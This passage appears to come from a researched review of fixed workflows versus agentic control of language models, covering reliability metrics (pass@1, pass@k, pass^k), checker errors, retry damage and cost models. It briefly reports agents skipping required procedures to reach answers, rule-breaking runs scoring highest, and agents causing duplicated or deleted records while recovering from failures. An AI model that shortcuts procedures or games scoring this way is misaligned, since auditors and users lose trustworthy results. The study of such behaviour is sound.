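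The study has 15,475 trials across 13 job types and four models. Each model attempted each task once in each arm, so the study did not measure whether a model would succeed again on the same task. Schabert and Peters counted a trial as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools. They counted successes only from those trials, to exclude correct answers reached by skipping the procedure. The table covers 12 of the job types, with rates in percent and changes in percentage points. The last column includes every correct answer, with 95% confidence intervals.

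| Model | Followed procedure, full text | Followed procedure, step by step | Success with procedure, full text | Success with procedure, step by step | Change in overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 | 95 | 61.0 | 67.5 | +2.3 (−0.7 to +5.4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 | 97 | 78.6 | 79.0 | −2.5 (−5.1 to −0.1) |
| GLM 5 | 92 | 99 | 84.8 | 82.0 | −4.7 (−6.9 to −2.4) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 | 99 | 85.5 | 83.8 | −3.8 (−6.0 to −1.5) |

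The three larger models had a higher overall success rate with the full text. This fits the idea that autonomy helps a model solve more tasks, although the rates are only averages from single trials. The smallest model did better with step-by-step delivery, mainly because it often lost track of a long procedure. The intervals are about as wide as those from an unpaired calculation, so a paired comparison could probably have narrowed them.

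The effect of step-by-step delivery varied widely between jobs. Averaged over the models, it raised success with the procedure by 39.8 points on detecting traffic spoofing, where models given the full text often failed to follow it. It lowered success by 21.6 points on classifying videos and 14.0 on detecting referral abuse. Those two procedures branch, and a model that sees only the current instruction cannot look ahead to see which distinction will matter later.

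How much autonomy appears to reduce success also depends on how success is defined. In a task that involved checking business details, models given the full text of the procedure reached 31% to 49% of their correct answers without following it. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would accept those answers, but an auditor would reject them. Releasing the steps one at a time cut the share to 8% or less. Part of that drop follows from the design, because the server withholds the next instruction until the model reports finishing the current one.

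The rule for counting a trial as following the procedure is lenient. If a trial had to call every expected tool, GLM's rate would be 87% with the full text and 84% with step-by-step delivery, and Kimi's would be 89% and 83%. Schabert and Peters warn that these stricter figures are unreliable too, because the benchmark does not list the tools each task actually requires.

They also measured the share of trials that used the most common sequence of tools for a type of job. This share rose for every model, including from 65% to 78% for DeepSeek, but the rise was statistically clear only for DeepSeek and GLM. The measure compares different tasks of the same type, not repeated trials of one task. On branching jobs, two customers with different problems should lead to different sequences, so a low share there may mean the model is working correctly.

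The two arms were not prepared equally either. Before the main experiment, Schabert and Peters corrected errors in the procedures using only records from the step-by-step arm and some of the tasks they later used for evaluation, which may have favoured that arm. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, the reverse of the COBOL study, so fixed control isn't always cheaper.

### Where fixed control raised average success

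In some studies the bounded configuration solved more tasks than the agent. The 2025 version of *Blueprint First, Model Second* tested a coded workflow on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. Qiu and colleagues report that, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the workflow had a success rate of 77.0% on retail tasks, compared with 69.2% for an agent that called tools freely. On airline tasks the rates were 56.0% and 46.0%. The workflow checked each proposed action against the company's rules and prompted the model to reconsider any action that conflicted with them.

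It also combined several small tools into larger ones, which reduced the number of tool calls in one retail task from 11 to 2. The improvement therefore comes from several changes together. Qiu and colleagues tried to separate their effects by adding them one at a time, and state that every version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the scores for the starting point match those listed elsewhere in the paper for GPT-4o, and the scores for the coded workflow alone match those for the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet. The 11.7-point gain that they credit to the checking step may therefore come partly from a change of model. They report only pass^1, which does not measure consistency over repeated trials.

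A later version of the paper compares the two kinds of control using Claude Sonnet 4. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the coded workflow completed 130 of 134 tasks in one attempt. Agents that could reflect on a failure and start again completed about 128 (95.5%) in up to three attempts. On 30 science experiments from ScienceWorld, the workflow solved 17 (56.7%) and an agent solved 13 (43.3%). Qiu and colleagues also report that the same workflow averaged 70.4% over three runs, with a spread of 1.9 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 56.7%. They give the spread only for their own system, so readers can't tell whether the agents varied more.

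Some of the science experiments, such as those on plant growth and genetics, require discoveries that a fixed procedure cannot anticipate. Both the fixed procedure and the agent failed on them, so the agent's freedom to choose its own steps did not help there.

Whether the fixed or the agentic version does better can also depend on the part of the system. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared the two in systems that look up documents before answering. The agent found better documents when rewording a question before searching, with an average ranking score of 55.6 out of 100 against 52.8 for the fixed version. It did worse at refining the list of documents, scoring 43.9 against 49.5 for a fixed step that reordered the results. The agent could search again if the first results looked poor, but it did so only about 10% of the time, and on average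 53% of the documents it retrieved were the same as before.

The agent could also decide whether to search at all. It decided more accurately than the fixed version on finance and grammar questions. But when verifying claims against Wikipedia, it ran a search for only 49.3% of the claims that needed one, compared with 84.4% for the fixed version.

### A search with equal time or equal attempts

Best-case success matters most when a system makes many attempts and keeps the best one. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run individual operations on a graphics processor. Worker agents write candidate kernels, and tests outside the model check that each is correct and measure its speed. A controller then chooses an existing kernel for the next workers to start from or has them begin a new design.

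Qu and colleagues compared a controller run by a language model with one written in code. The coded controller scored each kernel by its speed relative to the best so far, plus a bonus that shrank as more workers built on that kernel. Both arms used the same Claude model as the worker and had a 24-hour budget for each problem. For 38 of the 40 problems, both arms produced a correct kernel.

Given equal time, the model controller found the faster kernel on 35 of the 38 problems, and its kernels were 14% faster on average. It also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts as the coded controller. When Qu and colleagues counted only as many of the model controller's candidates as the coded controller had produced, the model controller found the faster kernel on 15 problems and the coded controller on 23. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the two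 were roughly equal per attempt.

Extra attempts alone can produce a large lead. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of finding a particular improvement, the chance that at least one finds it is 40% with ten attempts and 71% with 24.

The coded controller made fewer attempts largely because of its design. It waited for a whole batch of workers to finish before starting the next one, and it quickly reduced the number of workers assigned to each kernel, which left slots idle. The model controller filled each slot as soon as it became free. Unlike the coded controller, it also gave every worker a specific direction to try. Better code could keep all the slots full, so the result doesn't show that only a model can do this.

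The best choice of workers also depended on the controller. Claude workers beat a mixture of worker models on 28 of 38 problems under the model controller, but the mixture won on 25 under the coded controller. A developer who picks the model first and then the control structure could miss the best combination.

Qu and colleagues ran each arm once per problem, using an early version of their system. The experiment supports the claim that model-directed control can improve the best result found within a fixed time, but it does not show whether a second search would find an equally fast kernel.

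### Different agent software around the same model

Two benchmarks report pass^3 for the same model in different agent software. These comparisons test whether giving a model more tools and options makes it less consistent, but they cannot test fixed control because all the configurations are agentic.

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) used 284 software tasks that involve answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising programs. They ran several models three times per task in a minimal agent, which can only enter commands, and in the software that each model's developer supplies. The developers' software has more features, and some of it lets the model plan its work or delegate parts to other agents. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in their developers' software as in the minimal agent. The table gives the results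 in percent.

| Model | pass@1, minimal | pass@1, developer's software | pass^3, minimal | pass^3, developer's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 | 28.9 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.9 | 41.9 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 21.1 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7 | 25.2 | 11.3 | 13.9 |

The richer software scored higher on both measures with all four models. GPT-5.4 came closest to the expected trade-off, gaining 5.5 points on pass@1 but only 0.3 on pass^3. That is about 47 more successful trials but only one more task that passed every time, so nearly all of the extra successes were on tasks that it still failed at least once. Gemini gained more on pass^3 than on pass@1. The differences in pass^3 are between one and seven tasks, so most of them could be due to chance. The published intervals for pass@1 are probably too narrow, because they were calculated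 as if three trials of one task were three separate tasks.

*χ-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 75 health-insurance and patient-care cases, also with three trials each. The agent uses simulated office software and has a handbook of 1,290 documents. Claude Opus 4.7 had a pass@1 of 24.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 17.3% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Pass@3 was 41.3% and 37.3%, respectively, and pass^3 was 10.7% and 4.0%. With Claude Code, the model solved three more tasks at least once and five more in all three trials, so the higher pass@3 did not come with lower consistency, although the intervals overlap widely with so few tasks.

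### The comparisons side by side

The table lists what each comparison held constant and which arm did better. "Fixed" includes the intermediate designs in which code controls the order of steps.

| Study | Held constant | Trials per task in each arm | Measure | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lwin and Kumar | Model, prompts, tools, programs | Several, number not stated | Mean and worst-case accuracy | Fixed, by 1 point or less |
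| Lwin and Kumar | Same as above | Same as above | Runs that pass every test | Model-directed, by 1.6 to 3.4 points |
| Dhage | Model, job | 100 | Identical records of steps | Mixed at first; fixed once code checked the plans |
| Dhage | Same as above | 100 | Task success | No clear difference (97% to 100%) |
| Sureshkumar | Workflow, data | 5 to 10 | Final accuracy | Tie |
| Slack | Test flows; models differed | 20 or 40 | Failure rate on the longer test | Model-directed |
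| Adamidis and colleagues | Data, prompt; models differed | 4 | Identical numerical results | Fixed |
| Schabert and Peters | Model, procedure | 1 | Overall success | Model-directed for three larger models; unclear for the smallest |
| Qiu and colleagues, τ-bench | Model, tasks; tools differed | No repeats reported | pass@1 | Fixed, by 7.8 and 10.0 points |
| Qu and colleagues | Worker model, 24-hour budget | 1 search | Fastest kernel at equal time | Model-directed, on 35 of 38 problems |
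| Qu and colleagues | Worker model, number of candidates | 1 search | Fastest kernel at equal count | No clear difference |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Model, tasks; both arms agentic | 3 | pass@1 and pass^3 | Developer's software on both |
| *χ-Bench* | Model, tasks; both arms agentic | 3 | pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 | Claude Code on all three |

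## When one success is enough and when every attempt must succeed

A developer who has measured both arms still has to decide which metric to base the choice on. Jarmak distinguishes between situations where a system gets one attempt, can retry, or must succeed on every attempt. These correspond to pass@1, pass@k and pass^k, respectively.

### The argument for pass^k

The usual argument for ranking deployed systems by pass^k has three premises. Users get one attempt; a system can't, for example, issue a refund four times and keep the best one. Errors lead to lost money or trust. And the same job recurs, so even occasional failures will eventually affect a user. The conclusion is that the developer should deploy the configuration most likely to succeed every time.

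Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for customer service for roughly these reasons, but accept pass@k for writing code, where tests can identify a working program. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations also recommends pass^k for customer-facing agents and pass@k for tools where one success is enough, but notes that developers often care most about the first try when coding. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring consistency in in-car assistants, where a wrong action can distract or endanger the driver. In its tests, GPT-5.5 solved 87.7% of tasks at least once in three trials but only 59.9% in all three.

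In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, criticizes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A twenty-sided die that "passes" on one face has a pass@100 of 99.4%, although it passes on only 5% of rolls. Brooker argues that people who get one success in ten tries conclude that the product is junk.

The premise that users get one attempt supports using pass@1 rather than pass^k. If every user brings a different task once, the expected share of users served is pass@1, however the failures are distributed. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, that is 70% for the agentic arm and 63.7% for the bounded arm. Accounting for the harm from errors doesn't change the ranking. If a success adds value *b* and a failure subtracts *c*, the average value of a request is *b* × pass@1 − *c* × (1 − pass@1), which rises with pass@1.

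The argument therefore depends on the same task recurring. If a customer would bring the same task four times but leaves after the first failure, the expected number of successes is pass^1 + pass^2 + pass^3 + pass^4, which is 1.77 for the agentic arm and 2.47 for the bounded arm. If a customer instead brings four different tasks, each chosen at random, the chance that all four succeed is pass@1 raised to the fourth power, or 24.0% for the agentic arm and 16.5% for the bounded arm. Brooker also defends pass^k by arguing that people carry out several steps and are happy only if all of them work. That holds when the steps repeat one task, but a chain of different tasks can favour the arm with the lower pass^k.

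The value of *k* is also hard to justify. Brooker objects that some *k* makes any system look good on pass@k. Similarly, a large enough *k* makes any system look bad on pass^k. A configuration with a per-attempt success rate of *p* = 0.99 on every task has a pass^k of 37% at *k* = 100 and under 1% at *k* = 500. A defensible *k* is the number of times one user will rely on the system for the same task before anybody could correct a mistake.

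Pass^k gives a consistently wrong arm a score of zero, so the objection that such an arm is repeatable but useless doesn't apply. Its weakness is that it gives almost no credit for occasional success. At *k* = 8, the agentic arm scores less than 6% on each of the 35 tasks outside the script, despite a 70% success rate on them.

Rabanser and colleagues give two reasons for wanting consistency even if customers never return. The first is equal treatment. If an airline's agent approves a refund in three attempts out of five, customers with identical cases get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. The second is that developers can debug failures confined to a fixed set of tasks, like the bounded arm's in the refund table, or put safeguards around them. They add that reliability matters more as autonomy increases. An agent that fails unpredictably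 on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does. They also accept that variety can be an advantage, as in brainstorming.

### What retries require

Pass@k describes what users receive only if something can recognise a success, failed attempts have no lasting effects, and there is time and money for more attempts. The search for faster GPU kernels came close to meeting all three conditions, because tests checked each kernel, the system could discard bad ones, and the budget was 24 hours. A refund desk that pays out during the attempt fails the second condition. Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no person in the loop.

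The budget for repeated attempts is often the easiest condition to meet. With a perfect checker and at most four attempts per request, the agentic arm in the 100-task example completes 99% of requests and averages 1.4 attempts each.

Reliable checkers are harder to find. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper on repeated sampling, warns that unit tests can reject correct programs as well as accept incorrect ones. Rejecting a correct result mostly leads to extra attempts. If a checker rejects 10% of the agentic arm's correct results but never accepts a wrong one, the arm still completes 98% of requests within four attempts.

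Wrongly accepting a result does more damage, because it ends the search. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and a share *a* of wrong ones, independently each time. One attempt then produces an accepted result with probability *q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*, so the chance of ending with a correct result within *k* attempts is:

- (*p*/*q*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^k)

As *k* grows, this approaches *p*/*q*, and more retries cannot raise it above that limit. For *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 10%, the limit is 96%. For a hard task with *p* = 0.05 and the same checker, it is 34%, so about two thirds of the accepted results are wrong.

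Hard tasks also make the results accepted on later attempts less trustworthy. Suppose *p* is 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.05 on the other half, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong results. The share of accepted results that are wrong rises from 10% on the first attempt to 40% on the second and 61% on the third, because most of the easy tasks are already finished. The developer should stop after two attempts if a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, and after one if it does four times as much.

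Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in practice. They let models retry the HumanEval programming problems until a program passed the original tests, then graded it with a much larger set. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. At high enough penalties, the best number was zero. The models are old and the tasks are short, but the limit *p*/*q* applies to any model with an imperfect checker.

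Choosing the highest score instead of the first accepted result creates a similar problem. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, runs that broke the rules ranked at the top.

### Attempts that leave something behind

A real shop can't reset its records after a failed attempt, as benchmarks do between trials. In the τ-bench retail tasks by Yao and colleagues, a customer can return or exchange a delivered order only once, so an agent that exchanges the wrong item blocks the correct exchange.

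Sometimes it is unclear whether an attempt failed. *RetryBench* (2026) considers a tool call that times out. The action may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without appearing in the records yet. A retry completes the task if the action failed, but can create a duplicate in the other two cases. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) explains the usual remedy, an *idempotency key*, which is a label attached to a request so that repeating it with the same label has no further effect.

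*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured how often agents cause harm when they continue after a partial failure. It used a collection of recorded AppWorld runs in which agents worked by writing code. If a block of code adds an item to a cart and then crashes, the item stays in the cart, and the agent usually rewrites the block and runs it again. Among 143 cases in which the database confirmed that part of the code had taken effect, 30 recoveries did something harmful. The rate was 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%) after weighting the cases to represent all such failures in the collection. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, and the others deleted data or made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30, the damage remained at the end of the run.

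Idempotency keys helped less than expected. In a 17-case pilot, the one small model tested gave repeated actions new keys, so the software didn't detect the repeats. Keys based on the content of each call would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but they would also have matched legitimate repeats in 30 cases. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from one shopping app, and some of the wrong orders may have been ordinary planning errors, so the 24.6% figure may not hold elsewhere.

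To see the effect on pass@k, suppose each failed attempt has a 25% chance of doing permanent damage. With a perfect checker and up to four attempts, the agentic arm completes 90% of requests without damage, compared with 99% if failures were harmless. Unlimited retries would add less than a percentage point. Developers can prevent this damage by having the agent work on a copy of the records, or by holding back all changes until the checker approves them.

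A checker may also miss the damage. Trofimov and Novikov cite an experiment, Rubicon, which found that the grader for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, accepts a duplicated refund.

Retries are also of limited use when something in the environment misleads every attempt. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added hazards to AppWorld tasks, including messages from other people that contradict the user and actions that appear to fail but may have gone through. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the original tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the altered tasks when the best of four attempts counted. Of the 13 models that had four attempts, 12 scored lower with the best of four on the altered tasks than with a single attempt on the originals.

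### An expected-cost comparison

The 100-task example can show when each arm is cheaper. Suppose one request arrives for each task, a person can handle any request correctly at a cost of *H*, an uncaught wrong result costs *L*, and running either arm costs nothing.

Without a checker, the agentic arm fails on 30 requests, and nobody knows which, so its expected cost is 30*L*, where *L* is the cost of a wrong result. The bounded arm always fails on the 35 tasks outside its script. If code can recognise those tasks and send them to a person, they cost 35*H*, where *H* is the cost of a person handling one request. The arm's occasional failures on the other 65 add 1.3*L*. The two arms cost the same when *L* is about 1.22 times *H*. If a person costs $5 per request and a wrong refund costs $20, the agentic arm costs $600 and the bounded arm $201. If a wrong result costs only $3, the agentic arm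 is cheaper, at $90 against $179. Once a wrong result costs more than 50 times as much as a person's time, it is cheapest to have people handle every request.

The bounded arm's advantage depends on recognising the 35 tasks in advance. If code identifies only half of them, the break-even point rises to 1.56*H*. If it identifies fewer than 18%, the agentic arm is always cheaper. Pass^k doesn't appear in these totals. A high pass^k alongside a similar pass@1 suggests that an arm's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, but not that anyone can identify those tasks before running them.

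Adding a checker improves the agentic arm's results relative to the bounded arm's. In the next table, both arms get up to four attempts at each request with the same checker, and a person handles any request for which the checker accepts no attempt. The bounded arm still sends the 35 tasks outside the script straight to a person. The middle columns show the agentic arm's results in percent.

| Wrong results the checker accepts | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Sent to a person | Bounded arm is cheaper if *L* exceeds |
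|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Never |
| 10% | 95.4 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 8.7*H* |
| 20% | 91.8 | 7.9 | 0.3 | 4.6*H* |
| 50% | 82.3 | 17.6 | 0.1 | 2.1*H* |
| 100% (no checker) | 70.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 1.2*H* |

These figures assume that attempts cost nothing and do no damage. With a perfect checker, the agentic arm makes about 142 attempts per 100 requests. If running the script is still free, the agentic arm is cheaper only while each of its attempts costs less than about a quarter of *H*. That limit would matter for expensive work like the COBOL translations.

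### Using both arms

The developer can use both arms. If code can recognise the 35 tasks the script doesn't cover, it can send them to the agent and the other 65 to the script. Without a checker, this completes 88.2% of requests, far more than either arm alone. The expected cost is 11.8*L*, compared with 30*L* for the agentic arm. Sending the 35 tasks to a person instead is cheaper when *L* is more than 3.3 times *H*.

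With a perfect checker, the developer doesn't need to recognise those tasks in advance. The script can attempt every request once, and the agent can make up to three attempts at whatever the script fails. This completes 99.0% of requests, almost as many as allowing up to four agentic attempts, and uses about 50 agentic attempts per 100 requests instead of 142. It requires that the script leave no changes behind when it fails.

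An imperfect checker makes this order riskier. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong results, it will accept some of the script's output on tasks the script can't do. About 4.9% of requests then end with an accepted error, compared with 4.1% when the agent makes all four attempts.

Splitting a fixed number of attempts between two arms is less useful than one might expect. *Pdb or Not to Be* tested this with two coding agents on the 500 issues in SWE-benchVerified. One agent investigated bugs by typing commands into a shell, and the other used a debugger, which pauses a program to show its internal state. Both arms are agentic, and each ran three times with each of two models. The table gives the estimated chance, in percent, that at least one of two attempts succeeds.

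| Model | Two shell attempts | One of each | Two debugger attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 62.7 | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.7 | 60.0 | 47.8 |

For both models, two attempts with the shell agent solved more issues than one attempt with the shell agent and one with the debugger agent. In single runs, each agent solved issues that the other missed, but much of that difference disappeared when the researchers pooled all three runs. Another shell attempt would have solved many of the issues that only the debugger agent seemed able to solve.

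Replacing one of two shell attempts with a debugger attempt helps only if the debugger agent does better on the issues the shell agent tends to fail, meaning that the average of (1 − *p*_shell) × (*p*_debugger − *p*_shell) is positive. In the invented 100-task example, the equivalent average is negative, even though the arms have very different strengths. With a perfect checker, one agentic and one bounded attempt complete 89.1% of requests, while two agentic attempts complete 91.0%. The script's steadiness on 65 tasks doesn't make up for losing the second agentic attempt on the other 35.

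The researchers also tested an agent with both the shell and the debugger. When this agent and the shell-only agent each made one attempt, at least one succeeded on 65.6% of issues with Nemotron and 66.3% with GPT-OSS. This was about one percentage point more than two attempts by either agent, a small gain from combining two agents of nearly equal strength.

### How developers limit autonomy

Developers of working systems mostly control reliability by limiting what the model can do before a person steps in. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners in 2025 and analysed the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems for which respondents reported the number of steps, 68% ran at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. In interviews, teams attributed these limits to the difficulty of the problems, unpredictable planning and the time each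 step takes. Some teams also gave agents read-only access, so an engineer had to make any changes the agent proposed.

These figures show what teams chose to do, but not whether the limits made their systems more reliable. Many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks, and models have improved considerably since 2025. A system capped at ten steps isn't necessarily a bounded configuration, because the model may still choose each step.

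The survey also indicates how often these systems met the conditions for retries. Two thirds of the teams that answered could wait minutes or longer for a response, which often leaves time for another attempt. Automatic checks were less common. Of the 31 teams that described how they evaluate their systems, 74% relied on people and 42% used rule-based checks. Coding teams could compile a program and run its tests, but a team automating insurance approvals learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.
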